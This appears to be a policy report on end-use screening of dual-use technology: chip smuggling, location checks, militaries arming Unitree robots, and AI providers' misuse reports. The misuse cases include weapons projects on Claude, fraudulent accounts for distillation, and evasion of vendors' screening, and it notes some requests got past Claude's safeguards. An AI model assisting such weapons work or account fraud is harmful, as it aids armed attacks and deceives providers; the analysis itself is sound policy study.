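Other prosecutions involve far fewer chips. In *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the Justice Department announced charges against four people in the United States over exports of Nvidia chips to China. In another case, described in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the department alleges that three defendants sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to send to China through Thailand.

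BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, including cases involving drones for Mexican drug smugglers and aircraft parts for Venezuela. The number depends on how hard investigators look as well as on how much people smuggle. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips reached China rightly leaves out attempts known to have failed. But an evaluation of screening should include those attempts, because a refused order may show that a seller's check worked.

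### Location checks built into chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed that exported advanced chips be able to verify their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that only it holds and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It therefore can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

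A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless somebody extracts its key. A slow answer proves little, because network congestion also causes delays. No answer might mean that a smuggler has disconnected the chip or that an honest owner runs a secure site without internet access. An exporter could treat a long silence as a red flag and send an inspector, which would at least be a better way to choose whom to visit.

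These location checks would have made the alleged dummy servers much less useful. They would not show who uses a chip, since a customer in China can rent one that stays in Malaysia. A robot maker could check the location of internet-connected robots in the same way, but this would not show whether someone had mounted a gun on one.

### When the seller's own staff know

In the Cadence case, some employees of the company's Chinese subsidiary knew that the customer's name was an alias for a restricted military university. The case therefore fits poorly with how critics often describe diverted sales, as failures of detection that the seller would have stopped if it had known more.

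Employees also helped keep that knowledge from spreading by writing the university's name only in Chinese and removing references to the military, according to GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*. Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. It received only a 20 percent reduction in its penalty because it had not fully cooperated with investigators.

Cadence's sales staff detected the problem but did not act on it. Compliance staff may not have detected it, partly because colleagues hid it from them. Cadence needed a safe way for employees to report suspicious accounts, a reason for sales staff to use it, and reviewers who read the subsidiary's correspondence in Chinese.

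Other evidence suggests that failure to act is common. After 13 checks in China had unsatisfactory results, BIS did not put the parties on its watch list. In the Russia audit, 15 of 94 buyers whom officers could not verify were never added to the list, and one of the others was added almost two years later. One company in Hong Kong had no premises there and had ignored BIS's request for a check. The officer recommended adding it to the public Unverified List, which warns exporters about such buyers, but nobody nominated it, so an honest seller searching that list would have found no reason to refuse the company.

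Larger fines could give sellers a stronger reason to act on what they know. BIS's civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, and in February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials for exports to a listed company. It is too early to tell whether sellers have changed their behaviour. The rise in penalties could reflect more violations or better enforcement.

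### Whether leakage means failure

The chip figures can be read as evidence that screening has failed and that a buyer with enough money can get the chips it wants. Smugglers may have supplied a third of China's AI computing power, dealers openly advertise restricted chips, and universities with ties to the Chinese government can buy them through ordinary procurement.

Smuggling can also be read as the remnant of a much larger trade. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 9 percent of about 22 million worldwide. If China had obtained 22 percent, its share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, it would have had about 4.8 million. The comparison is crude because Nvidia also sold many chips for video games, and the Chinese government itself restricted imports of some Nvidia chips in 2025. But the gap is large enough that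 smuggling probably replaced only a minority of what the controls blocked.

Prices support the second reading. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. At those markups, a fixed budget buys only half to two-thirds as many chips as it would at the manufacturer's price. If smugglers could bring in unlimited chips at little risk, competition among dozens of dealers should have cut the markup to little more than the cost of shipping and paperwork.

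On this evidence, the chip controls have partly succeeded, and the leakage does not prove total failure. But most of the credit belongs to a ban on selling to an entire country, backed by prison sentences. Vendors' own screening deserves less credit. In the Super Micro case, the alleged front company bought servers for two years. In another case, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips as smuggled.

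Makers of small robots have fewer ways to control resale than chip companies do. Nvidia dominates its market, and its chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the company and the government can justify tracking some of them after delivery. A $2,000 robot has close substitutes, and most countries have no law against reselling it. An intermediary who buys one for somebody else takes little risk and can charge little extra, so screening is unlikely to produce a markup close to that on smuggled chips. Evidence from drones supports this, since DJI's products remained common on both sides of the front after the company withdrew from two countries at war.

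## Case reports of armed general-purpose robots

Most of what the public knows about armed small legged robots comes from video, because no agency routinely inspects the buyers and trade records don't show which robots are later armed. Unitree's record is the fullest, because the company promised in 2022 to review its customers' intended applications, and both Chinese soldiers and US Marines have since put weapons on its robots.

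### From the pledge to the firing range

In May 2024, about a year and a half after Unitree signed the open letter, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed the company's B1 robot in a joint exercise of the Chinese and Cambodian armed forces. Accounts of the footage differ on whether the robot was armed. A July 2025 study of Unitree's military ties by the investigative firm Kharon describes the B1s as working beside soldiers and armed quadcopters, and mentions no weapon on the robots themselves. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, by the policy analyst Charles Sun, describes them as carrying assault rifles. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth, Secretary Lutnick, and Chairman Carr* (2025) also mentions a rifle, citing a Guardian article of May 30, 2024.

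At least one B1 was very probably armed. *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Chinese state television showed a modified B1 firing a mounted assault rifle. Reuters (2025) had already reported armed Unitree robots in Chinese drills, based on state-media images. Kharon's description neither mentions nor rules out the gun, but it quotes a soldier who told CCTV that the robot could replace humans "in reconnaissance and target strikes".

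In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". According to Kharon, the video shows a robot with an automatic rifle on its back running across a training ground beside soldiers and hitting a target, and a close-up shows the logo of Unitree's Go2. The Go2 starts at about $1,600, a price that hobbyists as well as armies can afford.

The third case came on July 2, 2025, when Chongqing Vocational College of Intelligent Engineering posted pictures of a military training exercise. One Unitree robot carried a rifle, and another fired a rocket across an athletic field and set a target on fire. Kharon reports, citing state media, that students, teachers and a military training team had developed the demonstration together.

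A possible fourth case is much less certain. *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W, which has wheels on its legs, appeared in joint drills in Mongolia a few weeks before Unitree unveiled the model. If this timing is right, ordinary resale is an unlikely explanation, because the robot was not yet on sale. But this is a single report, and other Chinese companies make similar-looking robots.

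### The company's answer

Unitree's August 2025 statement, which attributed the military modifications to third parties, came after all three well-documented Chinese cases. Caixin Global's *Chinese Robot Startup Unitree Gears Up for Market Debut* (2025) reports that the company reaffirmed its civilian focus in early September, when it announced plans to sell shares. Unitree has also said it does not sell to China's military. Kharon found no record of how the army got the robots it used in its exercises.

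The statement, as Sun quotes it, does not describe the customer reviews that Unitree had pledged. Cost is probably a weak excuse for not vetting B1 buyers. Martina says only that the US list price of Unitree's B-series robot is below $100,000. If it were $50,000, the $500 of staff time in the earlier example would be 1 percent of the price.

Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions about the exercises, its dealings with the army or its university sales. In March 2025 China introduced new rules on what people may publish about the military, and Austin Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Kharon that Unitree could not disclose details of the army's use of its robots without breaking the law. Unitree might therefore have stayed silent whether it had refused military orders or filled them.

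Unitree may have been able to notice misuse remotely. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, security researchers reported in March 2025 that Unitree's robots came with an undocumented remote-access tunnel, enabled by default, and counted 1,900 connected machines. Anyone with the right key could apparently watch a robot's video. Caixin Global reports that Unitree reset passwords on the affected Go1 robots and shut down a cloud service that month. Video from such a tunnel could in principle reveal a rifle in front of the camera, but an army would probably keep its robots offline, and few customers would accept secret video monitoring as end-use screening.

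### Which universities bought from Unitree

Kharon searched Chinese procurement data from 2018 through May 2025 for the army's possible suppliers. It found at least eight universities that had bought Unitree products and held government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five Unitree customers were on US or Canadian export-control lists. Kharon also cites a Chinese news report that nearly 30 institutions had bought from Unitree over five years. The eight might therefore be roughly a quarter of Unitree's university customers, although the two counts cover different periods.

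That share has no comparison group. Sun cites a Chinese secrecy journal, which reported that more than 150 universities had credentials for classified weapons research by 2017. The country's strongest engineering schools are likely among them. If so, any company that sells research robots in China would have many such customers. Kharon's count is good evidence that Unitree did not avoid military-linked universities, but not that it sought them out.

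The most telling record concerns North University of China, which Kharon says is known for its role in weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after the open letter, the university stated that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". This is probably the name of an academic field, since the congressional committee cites a procurement notice from the same month whose title describes a project to develop the discipline of "Ordnance Science and Technology". The record does not establish that anybody planned to mount a gun on the robot, but it does establish that the robot was for a weapons programme, which should have prompted questions from anyone who had promised to review applications.

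Tongji University made a much larger purchase in March 2025, paying $1.15 million for Unitree products that included ten humanoids. The university said they were for research and student training. Kharon notes that Tongji has bid for army contracts before. Those bids would justify a phone call under the two-stage approach described earlier, but they are little evidence of what these particular robots are for.

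The records also do not show who made each sale. Unitree sells directly and through distributors, according to the May 2026 version of its prospectus. Kharon calls the universities Unitree's customers but does not report who signed each contract. If a distributor won the North University tender, Unitree may never have seen the notice. It would then have needed to require distributors to report end users, and it could also have searched public tenders for its brand name, as Kharon did.

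### What a list search would have found

The table applies a US seller's restricted-party search to five of these buyers, and then a simple question about purpose.

| Buyer | Name search on US lists | Question about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Match if the sale came after its 2020 listing | Depends on the laboratory |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics | Match if the sale came after its listing, soon after Harbin's | Depends on the laboratory |
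| North University of China | Kharon reports no listing by name | Should have caught it; the purpose was in the tender documents |
| Tongji University | Kharon reports no listing by name | Would probably have produced "research and training" |
| Chongqing vocational college | Kharon reports no listing by name | Would have caught it only if the college already planned the exercise and admitted it |

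Even the matches would have had little legal force for Unitree. The US Entity List restricts items under US jurisdiction, which mostly excludes robots that a Chinese company builds and sells inside China, unless US parts or technology bring them under the rules. The Chinese government's own lists would hardly help, because they exist to protect China's security and these universities do defence work for the state. A Chinese vendor could screen every domestic buyer against those lists and still legally supply all five.

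To keep its promise, Unitree would have needed its own list of customers to refuse. It could have started with the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that support China's arms industry and include Harbin and Nanjing, and added any institution licensed for classified weapons work. Kharon found this information in official documents and corporate filings. Applying the list would have been expensive, because sales to research and education customers made up 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sun, citing the prospectus.

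### Three explanations

Unitree says it sells civilian machines and other people arm them. Nothing public contradicts the claim that others arm them. Nobody has produced a contract between Unitree and the Chinese army, or evidence that Unitree's engineers fitted a weapon.

The House Select Committee on the CCP instead presents Unitree as an example of Chinese robot makers' "direct support" for the People's Liberation Army. Its letter cites the 2024 rifle, sales to military-linked universities and to police, government subsidies, and a 2025 partnership with Jianshe, a company that helped develop a military robot known as the Machine Wolf. Some of this evidence is weaker than the letter suggests. One of the two sources for the Jianshe partnership calls the cooperation speculation in its title. The notice cited for a sale of robots to Beihang University has a title about force-feedback gloves.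 The letter also puts a Hangzhou technology fund at $140 billion, ten times Kharon's figure.

Kharon later traced another link between Unitree and the Robot Wolf, an army platform that can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. The company Baweitong signed an agreement with the Wolf's maker in February 2026 and released a firefighting robot dog with Unitree the next month. A shared partner is very weak evidence that Unitree and the Wolf's maker share technology.

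Sun thinks Unitree "isn't really lying". In his account, state incentives brought Unitree military customers without the company looking for them. The industry ministry gave Unitree a status that gives it access to tax breaks and procurement, Hangzhou named it a priority firm, and it received 75.9 million yuan in tax benefits over nine months. Universities with military programmes then bought its robots through normal channels. In November 2025 the ministry made Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, a vice chair of the national committee on humanoid standards, whose members include people from a defence conglomerate and several of the Seven Sons universities. Because each step was good for Unitree's business, nobody had to order the company to help the army.

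Sun's theory fits the public record better than the committee's account because it explains the university sales without assuming a secret contract. But part of his argument is hard to test. He treats the lack of any reference to the military in the 364-page prospectus as evidence, although a company with no military business would also leave it out. Tax breaks for high-tech firms are weak evidence too, since they also go to companies whose products have no military use.

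Sun's explanation also doesn't excuse Unitree from screening its customers. Incentives make sales harder to refuse, but the 2022 pledge mattered only when refusing was against the company's interests. After May 2024, Unitree had reason to know that its robots were reaching the army. It could have asked distributors to account for the B1s they had sold, or published a rule against sales to weapons laboratories. No public record shows that it did either, though a Chinese company might avoid announcing such a rule.

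A refusal would probably not have kept armed robots from the Chinese army for long. China South Industries, a state-owned defence group, makes the Robot Wolf through a subsidiary. Baptista, reporting for Reuters in September 2026, describes a full-size humanoid made by Norinco, another state arms maker, which says the robot can do sentry duty and reconnaissance. The army issued a tender for a humanoid in May 2025, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone won it. Reuters also found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit. In the earlier displacement formula, r is close to 1 for a large army. Unitree's review could still have upheld the company's promise and kept its logo out of the video. It might also have stopped the Chongqing college, which has fewer alternatives.

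### Unitree's share prospectus

A company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks, so Unitree's Shanghai offering was an occasion to describe its military exposure and its controls. Kharon found no reference to military applications in the March 2026 filing. The risk factors in the May version include inventory, exchange rates, outsourced labour and the possibility that the United States could put Unitree on a list that limits purchases from it or exports of technology to it. None of the risk factors concerns military customers, misuse of the robots or checks on end use.

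Unitree announced its final prospectus on July 31, 2026. Reuters' *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO* (2026) describes the company's warnings about US tariffs, limits on government purchases, export controls and the possible loss of existing US approvals. These risks all come from government action, and the article mentions no disclosure about how customers might use the robots.

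### Armed robots outside China

US Marines fixed a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 and tested firing it remotely. Martina dates the exercise to September 2023 and Kharon to that November. Either date is less than a year and a half after the open letter. The United States now treats Unitree as a security threat. It isn't clear from either account how the Marines got the robot.

The US Army's attempts to buy Unitree robots are better documented. Federal agencies normally have to prefer American-made goods, but in September 2023 the Army obtained a waiver to buy two of the robots, arguing that US makers could not supply enough machines "of a satisfactory quality". Martina identifies them as Go2s, but the notice that the congressional committee cites is for the Go1, and a separate waiver for a Go2 followed a year later. Reuters could not establish whether the 2023 purchase went ahead. A vendor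 that read its customers' public notices would have found this one as easily as the North University tender.

Throwflame, a private company, sells a robot armed with a flamethrower. Malchano and the House Select Committee on the CCP both treat it as a resold Unitree machine. Throwflame advertises the weapon publicly, so Unitree could identify this customer from the advertising alone.

In 2021, the art collective MSCHF held a paintball event with a Boston Dynamics robot, and the company publicly criticised the event beforehand. There is no public record of what MSCHF told Boston Dynamics when it acquired the robot, so the case doesn't show whether sales staff asked about its intended use.

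So far, there is more evidence from Ukraine about drones than about walking robots. Baptista describes ground robots there that carry supplies and retrieve casualties. Foundation's two Phantom humanoids were sent there for tests. Martina writes that walking robots "aren't yet widely deployed on battlefields" anywhere.

### How each case went wrong

The table sorts the cases by the five failures described at the start, with the fact that would change the answer.

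| Case | Best fit | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| China–Cambodia exercise, 2024 | Onward transfer | Proof that Unitree sold to the army, which would make it declared military use |
| Chinese military video, 2025 | Onward transfer, with an ignored warning | Proof that the army bought its Go2 before the 2024 footage |
| Chongqing college, 2025 | Changed purpose | A plan for the exercise at the time of purchase, which would point to a lying buyer |
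| North University of China, 2022 | Declared military use | A distributor that kept the purpose from Unitree |
| US Marines, 2023 | Declared military use | A purchase through a reseller, which would make it onward transfer |
| Throwflame's flamethrower robot | Ignored warning | Proof that Unitree stopped supplying the company |
| Spot with a paintball gun, 2021 | Changed purpose | A false statement to Boston Dynamics, which would make it a lying buyer |
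| Phantoms in Ukraine, 2026 | Declared military use; no promise broken | Nothing likely, since the maker sent them itself |

Several of these classifications rest on thin evidence because no vendor has published its invoices. There is no public proof that a buyer lied in any of the eight cases, whereas every buyer in the covert purchase tests was fake. If the classifications are roughly right, better questions at the point of sale would have helped Unitree less than controlling its distributors and consistently acting when its robots appeared armed on television.

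But the sample is biased toward that conclusion. A buyer who lied to get a robot has good reason not to film it with the maker's logo showing. The people in these cases wanted an audience. The Chinese military was making propaganda, MSCHF was making art, and Throwflame was advertising a product.

The cases can't provide a failure rate, because soldiers can arm robots without releasing a video. They involve perhaps half a dozen identifiable armed Unitree robots, equal to about 0.02 percent of the 33,294 four-legged machines the company sold from 2023 to 2025, and that figure is only a minimum. The cases also don't prove that Unitree screens worse than its competitors. By 2023 it had over 60 percent of the world market for four-legged robots by units sold, according to Sun, so most armed robots on film would be Unitree's even if every maker were equally careless.

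Successful screening is even harder to see, because there is nothing to film when a vendor turns away a dangerous buyer or a laboratory spends five years studying how robots walk on rubble. The public knows about the grenade deal that Boston Dynamics abandoned only because its employees objected. The videos don't show whether Unitree has refused any army orders.

### How the United States responded

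American measures restrict Unitree as a supplier but not its choice of customers. The Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and added Unitree again in June. Martina reports that the designation limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology but falls short of a sanction. Chan reports in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* that Beijing rejects the claim behind the list. Chan (2026) reports in *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* that the Federal Communications Commission's import ban of July 2026 covers new foreign-made four-legged robots as well as humanoids. Unitree says its current models keep their US approvals, so an American can still buy a Go2 without telling anyone what it is for. The United States accounted for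 13.3 percent of Unitree's revenue in 2025, which limits how much pressure a ban can put on the company. China's new export licences will not affect a sale from Hangzhou to Harbin, because the robot stays in China.

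## What cloud and model providers' records show

Robot makers often learn that someone has armed their product only when a video of it becomes public. Model providers can search their own logs for misuse, and since 2024 the largest providers have published some of what they find.

### What the providers choose to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly report on operations they have shut down. These reports are typically case studies of who the customers seemed to be, what they used the model for and how the company responded. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes only ten cases, four of them probably of Chinese origin. Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, and that Iranian groups used them most.

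Microsoft's security reports also cover fraud. In April 2025 the company said it was blocking about 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour, or roughly 14 billion a year. Because software made these attempts, the figure does not show how many people with a forbidden purpose failed to get an account.

The companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. Anthropic also publishes totals for bans and appeals, but these count weapons engineers and spammers together.

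A company also has reasons to prefer publishing cases in which it caught a foreign adversary, and its reports cannot include misuse that nobody noticed. The reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they do not reliably show how often.

Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" comes closer to giving a base rate. The search found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

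### Weapons projects caught in use

The September report describes six cases of conventional weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic found all six while the customers were using Claude, its AI model, and reports stopping none at sign-up.

The Yemeni group worked on guidance software for a rocket and on two missile programmes. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation tools that ran without Claude, so it could keep using them after the ban.

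In China, one customer drafted a specification for an anti-torpedo system. Another built software for choosing which air defences to attack, produced 12 versions of it, and at one point set its default targets to 12 sites in Taiwan. A third collected public information on directed-energy weapons.

A small Russian team tried to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, which used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. If a sign-up form had asked for the customer's purpose, "freelance software development" would have been a true answer for most of the accounts. The team opened them between late 2025 and early 2026 and began work on the swarm in mid-May. It may therefore have had no weapons plan when it signed up, which fits the changed purpose described at the start.

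The other Russian customer was a procurement manager who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The resulting letters to suppliers hid the intended end users, and one order described a civilian medical purpose. In effect, the customer used one vendor's product to get past other vendors' end-use screening. Anthropic says such work is hard to spot because each request looks mundane.

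Anthropic does not serve China or Russia, so at least five of the six customers had got past its country check. This is strong evidence that the check does not stop a determined customer. The case studies do not show how many others the check turned away, because they do not include people refused at sign-up.

The case closest to an armed robot involved a hobbyist. In January 2025, videos spread online of a rifle on a motorised mount that aimed and fired, apparently with blanks, in response to commands spoken to ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off the developer, who posted under the name STS 3D. The company told the news site Futurism that it had identified the policy violation itself and had told the developer to stop before Futurism asked about it.

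The videos were already public, so it is unclear from OpenAI's statement whether its monitoring found the turret or someone at the company saw the clips. The ban removed only the voice control. The hobbyist still had the rifle, mount and motors, and could have replaced ChatGPT with an open-weight model.

### False accounts by the thousand

The clearest evidence on sign-up checks comes from companies that copied Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. But Anthropic does not sell access to companies in China, so if it correctly identified these customers as based there, its sign-up screening failed for every account, whatever the purpose.

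Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. It then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes false customers had used most.

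The copying continued. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times February's total for all three companies. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts carried nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

These figures show that thousands of false customers could still get in despite tighter verification. They do not prove that it achieved nothing, because it covered only some routes and Anthropic may have become better at recognising false accounts. A check that catches a fixed share of attempts mainly raises the number of attempts needed. To open 5,000 accounts, a company must try 25,000 times if the check catches 80 percent of attempts, and 500,000 times if it catches 99 percent. Even 500,000 attempts are a serious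 obstacle only if each one costs real money or needs a real person.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Outsiders cannot inspect its logs. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The September report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. A DeepSeek user was working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. If Anthropic is right, these people were end users of Claude without knowing it, and no check on the account holder would have identified them.

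### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Cloud companies see less of what their customers do, and the best-known military case became public through journalists. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Much of the data was in the Netherlands.

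Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after reports and employee protests, the company said a first review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

After the August report, Microsoft hired an outside law firm for a second review. On September 25 it announced it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry used AI services and stored data in the Netherlands. It disabled some of the unit's storage and AI subscriptions but continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

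The review used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's stored data. Such records could have prompted questions earlier, since a vendor has good reason to ask what an intelligence unit is storing when the unit rents an unusually large amount of storage abroad. Microsoft could not have answered that from billing data alone, but it could have asked the customer and checked the answer against the services in use.

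The cut-off probably had little effect on surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The unit had about seven weeks to leave between that article and the cut-off.

### Restricted chips for rent

Journalists have also found most of the public evidence on Chinese customers renting advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. In August 2024, a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 state-linked entities that had sought access to restricted US technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through an intermediary on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. US export rules did not forbid the purchase.

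The cloud scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 would not have covered such a customer. Even at a low price of $3 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys about 3 × 10²² operations on the chips in the earlier example, roughly one six-hundredth of that example's threshold. The university's public tender named the chips it wanted, so a provider could have learned more from that notice than from its own usage records.

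Larger arrangements have been legal too. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia. INF Tech said it did no military research. The deal covered about three times as many chips as the H100 threshold in the US rule of November 2026, and each Blackwell chip is considerably faster than an H100, so a similar deal today would probably need a licence.

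These cases show that restricted companies rent chips abroad, but not how many do or what they use the chips for. Cloud companies publish far less about the customers they refuse than model providers do about those they ban.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta releases the parameters of its Llama models under a licence that forbids military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army, including some from its Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. They trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues and intended it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions.

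Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It had no account to close, so it could do little else. Outsiders learned of the project only because the researchers published a paper, and the paper is not evidence that soldiers ever used ChatBIT. Days after the report, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama for military work. In practice, the licence may therefore have mainly restricted American contractors, who had reason to obey it until Meta made the exception.

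### How each case came to light

The table covers these cases and one from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). The additional case is an apparent surveillance operation that seems to have originated in China and used models from OpenAI and another US company.

| Case | How it came to light | Length of access |
|---|---|---|
| Yemeni rocket and missiles, Claude | Caught in use | Not published |
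| Chinese anti-torpedo system, Claude | Caught in use | Not published |
| Chinese air-defence targeting, Claude | Caught in use | Not published; long enough for 12 versions |
| Chinese directed-energy research, Claude | Caught in use | Not published; dozens of sessions |
| Russian drone swarm, Claude | Caught in use | Up to about three and a half months of weapons work |
| Russian procurement, Claude | Caught in use | Not published |
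| Apparent surveillance operation, ChatGPT | Caught in use | Not published |
| Gun turret, ChatGPT | Caught in use, according to OpenAI; videos were public | Not published |
| Alibaba's copying, Claude | Caught in use | At least May to July 2026 |
| Israeli military unit, Azure | Exposed by outsiders | About three years |
| Shenzhen University, Amazon cloud | Exposed by outsiders | Not published |
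| INF Tech, Indonesian data centre | Exposed by outsiders | No cut-off reported |
| ChatBIT, Llama | Exposed by outsiders | Permanent |

No provider reports stopping any of these customers at sign-up. Every case detected during use involved a hosted model, and outsiders uncovered every cloud and open-weight case. This pattern is expected given how much each kind of vendor can see, although reporters also have little reason to investigate a customer whom OpenAI or Anthropic has already banned.

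### A known customer that rejects the limits

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did not hide its identity from Anthropic or lie about its plans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

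Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its ordinary ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department had asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

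The department argues that a government answerable to voters, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military uses to pursue. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, argues that the armed forces face operational uncertainty when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

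Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers. The reliability argument is stronger, because a maker usually knows its product's failures better than a buyer does. On surveillance, Anthropic asked for a limit that Congress had not imposed, and a seller has less claim to special knowledge there.

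After Anthropic refused to give way by a February 27, 2026 deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert government systems, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found the evidence of a sabotage risk very thin, but noted that the department was free to choose another vendor. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared"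 Anthropic might alter Claude to block functions the department considered authorised.

Anthropic asked the Washington court on October 13 to reconsider its decision (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The company argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, Morse wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

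The department had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Korean news site inews24, citing the BBC, reports that removal took about two months longer than planned because Claude was part of several systems, and that the department expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of uses it opposed, but the department has other suppliers if it wants AI for those purposes, so the refusal may only have delayed them.

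Monitoring would not have helped Anthropic enforce its terms. The California court found that the limits on military use were "purely contractual", and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technologically nor see directly how the department used Claude. The department's version recorded risk scores for requests, but Anthropic could not read them. Because Anthropic lacked access, the court also doubted that it could sabotage a deployed system. A military customer would have more reason to distrust a provider that could police its use of the model.

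The dispute also changes how much a seller could lose by refusing an order. The earlier formula included only the profit on that order, but a government can make the seller lose other customers too. Sellers who watched this dispute may drop their limits for military buyers.

### Whether monitoring beats vetting

For hosted models, the published evidence supports monitoring more than the light checks providers now make at sign-up. Monitoring found customers whom country checks had missed, and it can respond if a customer's purpose changes later. But the evidence shows that monitoring finds misuse, not that it prevents much of it.

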